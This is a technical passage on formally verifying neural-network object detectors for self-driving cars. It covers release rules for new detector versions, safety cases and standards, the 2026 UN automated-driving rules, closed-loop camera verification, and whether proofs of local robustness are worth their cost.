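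| Method | What it keeps | Valid for new weights? | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN | Useful splits | Yes, with the same architecture | 1.25 to 4.43 after quantisation, sometimes below 1 after larger changes |
| Olive | Splits and the most suspicious cases | Yes, with the same architecture | Better than IVAN if a counterexample exists |
| FANC | Regions in middle layers | Yes, after checking each region again | Up to 4.1 |
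| Learned conflicts | Impossible combinations of units | No | 1.35 and 1.92 |
| BaVerLy | One calculation for several images | No | 2.3 on average |

The tests of IVAN, Olive, learned conflicts and BaVerLy used image classifiers and small control networks, not object detectors. The speed-ups are also too small to change which detectors a verifier can handle. Halving a 42-hour run would save 21 hours, but it doesn't help when the verifier cannot compute bounds for the network at all.

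### A rule for releasing a new version

Singh describes a deployment process in which engineers release a network if it is proved trustworthy and otherwise repair or retrain it. Requiring proof of every property is too strict for a detector. In the YOLO benchmark, this requirement would have blocked a network because six queries remained undecided, even though no tool found a counterexample.

A more practical rule compares the new version with the current one, query by query:

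| Current version | New version | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Stop the release. The new version fails on an image that the current one provably handles. |
| Unknown | Unsafe | Run the counterexample through the current version. If that also fails, the problem is not new. |
| Safe | Unknown | Repeat with a longer limit or another verifier. If the result stays unknown, record a lost proof. |
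| Unsafe or unknown | Safe | Record an improvement. |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Keep the query on the list of known failures. |

A person should be able to override the first rule, because a new version may lose one proof but find many more pedestrians overall. Whoever overrides it should record the decision, the reason and the counterexample image. The manufacturer should also set the permitted number of lost proofs before the run, because it is tempting to raise the limit after a promising version exceeds it.

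An unknown verdict should never count as safe. Elsaleh and colleagues follow this rule in their traffic-sign experiment, where a timeout has the same effect as a counterexample. For a release, it is better to report the two separately, because a counterexample shows a real failure while a timeout may only mean that the query is hard. The simple random test from the sixth section can add some information about an undecided query, but the pipeline should store its result as a test, not a proof.

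### Comparing two versions with different timeouts

Suppose the verifier returns the following verdicts for 1,500 queries:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown | Share of true properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1,200 | 150 | 150 | between 80% and 90% |
| New version | 1,150 | 100 | 250 | between 77% and 93% |

The new version has fewer proofs but also fewer counterexamples, so it could be better or worse, because the two ranges overlap. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen warn that undecided queries can lead to a wrong conclusion about which of two networks is more robust. Comparing only the queries decided for both versions doesn't fully solve this, since the undecided ones are probably not typical.

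Both versions need the same verifier, settings and hardware. A limit on the number of cases is more reproducible than a limit in seconds, which can give different verdicts when the machine is busy. If the pipeline reuses the current version's tree to verify the new one, the new version gets an advantage, and an additional proof may come from a better search rather than a better detector. With reuse, IVAN solved up to four queries per network that the verifier without reuse could not finish in time. Running both versions from scratch is fairer for the queries that decide a release.

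A small difference between versions can also be due to chance. For example, retraining might leave 12 previously proved cases with counterexamples, while 5 cases that had counterexamples are now proved. If each change were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 12 of the 17 would be lost proofs about 7% of the time.

### Why a fixed image set wears out

A fixed regression set makes versions easy to compare, but developers gradually adapt the detector to it. They may do this without training on the images, by trying new versions until one passes. Suppose each version is robust on 90% of all relevant objects, and the rule requires robustness proofs for at least 95 of the 100 objects in the set. A single version has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the team tries 20 versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. Versions of the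 same detector are not fully independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the passing version would still look better than it is.

The pipeline should therefore use a fixed set of images to detect regressions during development and a fresh random sample to get a less biased estimate before a release. Both versions of the detector have to be verified on the fresh sample. With 100 images, three objects per image and a limit of 100 seconds per object, this takes at most 17 hours in total on one GPU. The images can then be added to the fixed set, but they cannot be used in a fresh sample again.

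### Returning counterexamples to training

A counterexample needs no new label, because the car in the altered image has the same true box as in the original. A script can therefore add it to the training data. Experiments by Elsaleh and colleagues include a spacecraft problem that uses this approach, in which a network has to learn a function that certifies that the spacecraft reaches its goal safely. The verifier searches for states that violate the conditions the function must meet, the program adds them to the training data, and training resumes. The complete process generated 680 queries.

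That network only has to satisfy the conditions, so it has no other accuracy to lose. A detector also has to find objects in ordinary images, and how much accuracy it loses depends on how far the repair goes. Ugare and colleagues mention fine-tuning methods that correct particular inputs while preserving accuracy on the original training data. Training for robustness around every image lowers accuracy much more: the certified CIFAR-10 networks in the fifth section labelled only about 57% of images correctly for changes of up to 8/255. Neither result measures the loss for a road detector, so the pipeline has to measure accuracy after each round, separately for pedestrians and other important classes.

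Adding a counterexample to the training data doesn't guarantee that the property will hold. The retrained detector may handle that image and fail on another in the same perturbation set. The changed weights also invalidate the existing proofs for all other images. Five rounds with a full verification run after each could take almost nine days on one GPU. It takes less compute to run only attacks between rounds and start the verifier once they stop finding failures.

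## What does a verified property contribute to the safety case for a vehicle?

A manufacturer that has chosen a detector version for release still has to show that the whole vehicle is safe. It does this in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of new UN rules by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

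A safety case divides this overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a car that has to stop for pedestrians, they might include the following:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What a verifier can add |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled images cover the road scenes that the car will meet | Data analysis, expert review | Nothing |
| The detector finds the pedestrians in these images | Accuracy tests | Nothing |
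| Small changes to these images do not make the detector lose them | Attacks, random tests | Proofs for individual images, if the detector is small enough |
| The detector on the car's chip behaves like the tested one | Comparison of outputs | Proofs with a margin for rounding and conversion |
| Tracking, other sensors and braking make up for the remaining misses | Simulation, track tests | Proofs for very simple vehicles and scenes |
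| Conditions on the road stay within those tested | Monitoring in the car and after the sale | Nothing |

The overall claim depends on all six, and even a complete set of proofs for the third would not reduce the uncertainty in the other five.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. Its 2018 edition recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four risk levels, but doesn't require it. This advice suits software with a precise specification, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

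ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that do the wrong thing although nothing is broken, such as a detector that misses a person in an unusual costume. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger such behaviour and reduce the risk from those they haven't found. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, addresses machine learning in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, largely leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer.

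ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is the standard closest to the subject. It explains how to use formal methods on neural networks during design, testing, deployment and operation. One of its four types of property, stability, corresponds to local robustness. The standard gives developers a methodology and presents formal methods as a complement to other evidence. A third part, still a draft, covers statistical methods, which would suit the sampling guarantees in the sixth section.

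### Rules for automated driving in late 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries that apply the version under a 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

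UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. For the 1958 version, however, the official notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the countries object.

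The UN rules on automated driving require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after the sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an index of UN documents, also lists virtual, track and real-world testing. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs notes that the drafts rely less on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. None of these summaries mentions a requirement for formal proof, but a manufacturer could include proofs in its evidence.

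The rules exclude driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, so many detectors in ordinary cars fall outside them. The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. It is accepting comments until July 2027.

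Regulators are still working out how to assess the evidence. In documents that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the United Kingdom points out that some requirements in the new regulation have no matching assessment. The Netherlands proposes to regulate AI through the manufacturer's processes, so that an updated model would not need a new approval. Under that proposal, the pipeline from the previous section would matter mainly to the manufacturer and its auditors.

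Japan wants regulators to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a model may not output bounding boxes, in which case the properties in the third section could not be defined for it.

### From a missed frame to a collision

A detector property usually concerns one image, while a collision develops over many. A car driving at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 30 images per second moves about 0.46 metres between images. It needs 13.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², plus 4.2 metres if the software and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. If a pedestrian comes into view 25 metres ahead, the detector has the remaining 7 metres, or about 15 images, to find the pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

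If the detector misses the pedestrian in the first ten images, the car still stops in time. If it misses the pedestrian in the first 25, the car hits them at about 29 km/h.

Other parts of the vehicle can loosen or tighten these limits. Tracking software can keep following a known pedestrian when the detector misses them in a few images, but it may also need several detections before it starts tracking a new pedestrian. Radar or lidar (a laser scanner) may detect the person independently of the camera.

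The average miss rate is a poor measure of risk because misses tend to come in runs. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images that follow a detection, but in 90% of those that follow a miss. Over a long period, it misses one image in eleven. The chance that it misses 15 particular images in a row is 1/11 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 2%. If misses were independent, the chance would be less than one in a quadrillion at the same average rate.

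A local robustness proof doesn't cover a run of consecutive camera images, because each image shows the scene from almost half a metre closer than the last and usually falls outside the perturbation set.

A detector can also find the pedestrian and still cause the car to brake too late. Suppose the car estimates distance from the height of the box, and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A person 1.7 metres tall appears 68 pixels high at 25 metres. A box with the correct width but half the height still has an IoU of 0.5, so it passes at the usual threshold, but the car estimates the distance as 50 metres. If this error persisted and the car waited until the last moment to brake, it would start braking 9 metres from the person instead of 18.

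### Verifying the camera, the network and the movement together

Closed-loop verification covers the whole cycle in which the camera records an image, the network responds, the vehicle moves, and the camera records a different image. The property concerns the outcome, for example that the vehicle never hits anything.

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues model a drone that follows a road. Its camera has 49 by 49 pixels, and a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers chooses left, straight or right. The surroundings are computer-generated from coloured triangles. They check whether the drone reaches a target without a collision from every position in a small starting region.

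A region contains infinitely many positions, but a digital camera produces the same image from many of them. The program AirVerif divides the starting region into parts so that every position within a part gives the same image. It then runs the network once for each part and moves the part in the chosen direction. This avoids bounding the network but produces a huge number of parts in detailed scenes. The test scenes had between 36 and 786 edges.

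Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace the exact images with ranges. Their program, CamVerif, works roughly as follows:

1. For every pixel, calculate the range of colours that the camera could record from anywhere in the region.
2. Use alpha-beta-CROWN to find out which directions the network could choose for images in these ranges.
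3. Move the region in each possible direction, and check whether it touches an object on the way.
4. Repeat this for every new region until all of them lie in the target area.
5. If a region touches an object, trace the collision back to the earlier positions that could have led to it. Divide these into smaller regions and calculate tighter ranges.
6. Discard the parts from which the network would choose another direction. If a path to the object remains, the verdict is "unsafe". If none does, the collision came only from the approximation, and the search continues.

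The program uses distance to keep the colour ranges narrow. Suppose a red surface is about 10 metres away and a green one about 20. If the red surface covers a pixel from every position in the region, the program can ignore the green one. If the red surface covers the pixel from only some positions, the range has to include red, green and perhaps the background.

CamVerif finished 28 test cases, proving 21 safe and finding collisions in seven. They included larger scenes and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. The table shows some of the results:

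| Scene | Edges | Distance to target | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest road | 36 | 10.5 m | safe | 3.4 minutes |
| Road that required 240 smaller regions | 39 | 10.5 m | safe | 3.2 hours |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | safe | 48 minutes |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | safe | 36 hours |
| London street | 68,400 | 10.5 m | safe | 82 hours |
| Trees, longer flight | 9,987 | 25.5 m | undecided | stopped after 20 hours |

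AirVerif got stuck on all the larger scenes, so the use of ranges is an advance. But none of the five longer tests produced a verdict within 20 hours. The starting regions are typically cubes with sides of only 1 cm, and covering one square metre at a single height would take 10,000 of them. If each took 3.4 minutes, that would be almost 24 days of computing for the simplest road.

The model leaves out most of what makes driving difficult. Nothing else in the scene moves, the vehicle has no size, and the camera has no noise and always points in the same direction. The network chooses a direction and doesn't detect objects. A similar method could check whether a detector makes a car brake in time, but a detector with 640 by 640 inputs would run into the memory problem from the fifth section at every step.

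As written, the procedure also computes sound ranges only if each triangle has a single colour. The camera model blends the colours of a triangle's three corners, but the range calculation uses only one of them.

A correct proof covers only the generated scene, not the real street. Habeeb and colleagues cite an experiment by Fremont and colleagues that repeated simulated tests on a real track. Of the runs that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Of those that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. The experiment tested simulation rather than proofs, but a proof about a simulated scene also depends on how closely the scene matches the real world.

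### Replacing the images with a model of the errors

Other researchers leave out the images and model only how perception fails and how often. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) combines such a model with the controller and the vehicle's movement in a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each step between them, like the example with runs of missed images. A program can then calculate the probability of reaching an error state, such as a collision.

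The 2025 method builds a separate error model for each condition, whereas earlier work often used one for all of them. A model that averages over day and night is probably wrong for both. The program needs only the detector's recorded errors, so the detector's size hardly matters, but the result is only as reliable as those records.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this weakness by adding a check after the proof. The method builds the error model from sample runs, calculates a safety guarantee, and then tests whether the guarantee still holds where the system will operate. A carmaker could repeat this check before selling a car in another country.

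*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of the surroundings instead. The method divides the starting positions into cells, looks for unsafe paths, and recomputes any it finds with more precise arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. The proof depends on a second, unverified network, as it does with the generative networks in the fourth section.

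### Is local robustness worth proving?

Supporters of formal verification can point to the limits of testing. Habeeb and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 30 billion miles of test driving, or a billion hours at 30 miles per hour, to show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours. A new version of the detector could change the result. A proof also covers every image in its perturbation set, whereas attacks can miss counterexamples. Engineers can find a failure on a server before anyone drives the car, and an auditor can repeat the query with a different verifier.

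The new UN rules allow car manufacturers to argue for safety with evidence other than formal guarantees. Ladner and colleagues call such guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical applications, which is too strong for cars, although they also describe neural network verification as an open problem.

The main objection to using local robustness as safety evidence is that it concerns the wrong inputs. A detector is more likely to encounter an overturned truck or a person in a costume than a familiar photograph with every pixel changed by one intensity level. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Pasareanu et al., 2025) lists missing specifications and changes in the surroundings among the main obstacles to verification. Simulation can include whole scenes, and road data contain situations that no engineer thought of.

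The computing time used for proofs could instead be used to run the detector on recorded driving. The test run in the previous section took up to 42 hours on one GPU. If the same GPU can run the detector on 100 images per second, it could process 15 million images in that time, or 140 hours of driving.

Monitoring cars on the road measures something much closer to accidents. The European Commission studied 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in SHRP2, a collection of recordings of human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But monitoring finds a problem only after the car is on the road, so there is good reason to want other evidence first.

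Supporters of verification can reply that proofs supplement road tests, as ISO/IEC recommends, and that perturbation sets can include changes in lighting or partly hidden objects. The comparison of computing time also leaves out the cost of driving the cars and labelling the recordings. A verifier can reuse images that people have already labelled.

Experiments from earlier sections give some support to each side. An attack that made small changes to KITTI road images more than halved a standard detector's accuracy score. But when Liu and colleagues added random noise to everyday photographs, most of the objects that YOLO11x missed were probably ones it also missed without noise. Improving detection in unaltered images is therefore likely to prevent more misses in ordinary driving than proving robustness around images the detector already handles correctly.

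Deliberate attacks are a weaker reason for proofs than the KITTI result suggests. An attacker who can slightly change every pixel of a car's camera image has access to the camera data and could replace the image entirely. A sticker on a road sign is a more practical attack, but it falls outside the set of perturbations that proofs usually cover.

These experiments do not show how many accidents each method would prevent for the same money. A carmaker could investigate part of this question with its own driving records, by running robustness queries on the last image in which the detector found an object before losing it. If these queries fail much more often than queries on objects the detector never lost, a lack of local robustness is a useful warning sign. If they fail equally often, the proofs add little to the safety case for normal driving.

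### Use by carmakers and in aviation

The clearest link to a carmaker in the earlier sections is the research by Cheng and colleagues on a network from Audi, but it does not document how Audi approves a release. Carmakers generally keep such procedures confidential, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody uses verification internally.

Aviation companies have published more. In 2023, Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) released a joint report on formal methods for machine learning. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor data, a much smaller problem than detecting objects in images. Airbus researchers contributed to the IoU method described in the third section and tested it on runway images.

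A runway is easier to specify than a pedestrian because its position, size and shape are known, so software can use the aircraft's position to calculate where the runway should appear in the image. Aircraft also approach a runway along a narrow range of paths. Habeeb and colleagues describe earlier research that used these constraints to verify a camera-based landing system in a closed loop. That work still had to reduce the runway to a simple geometric shape and the camera image to black and white pixels.
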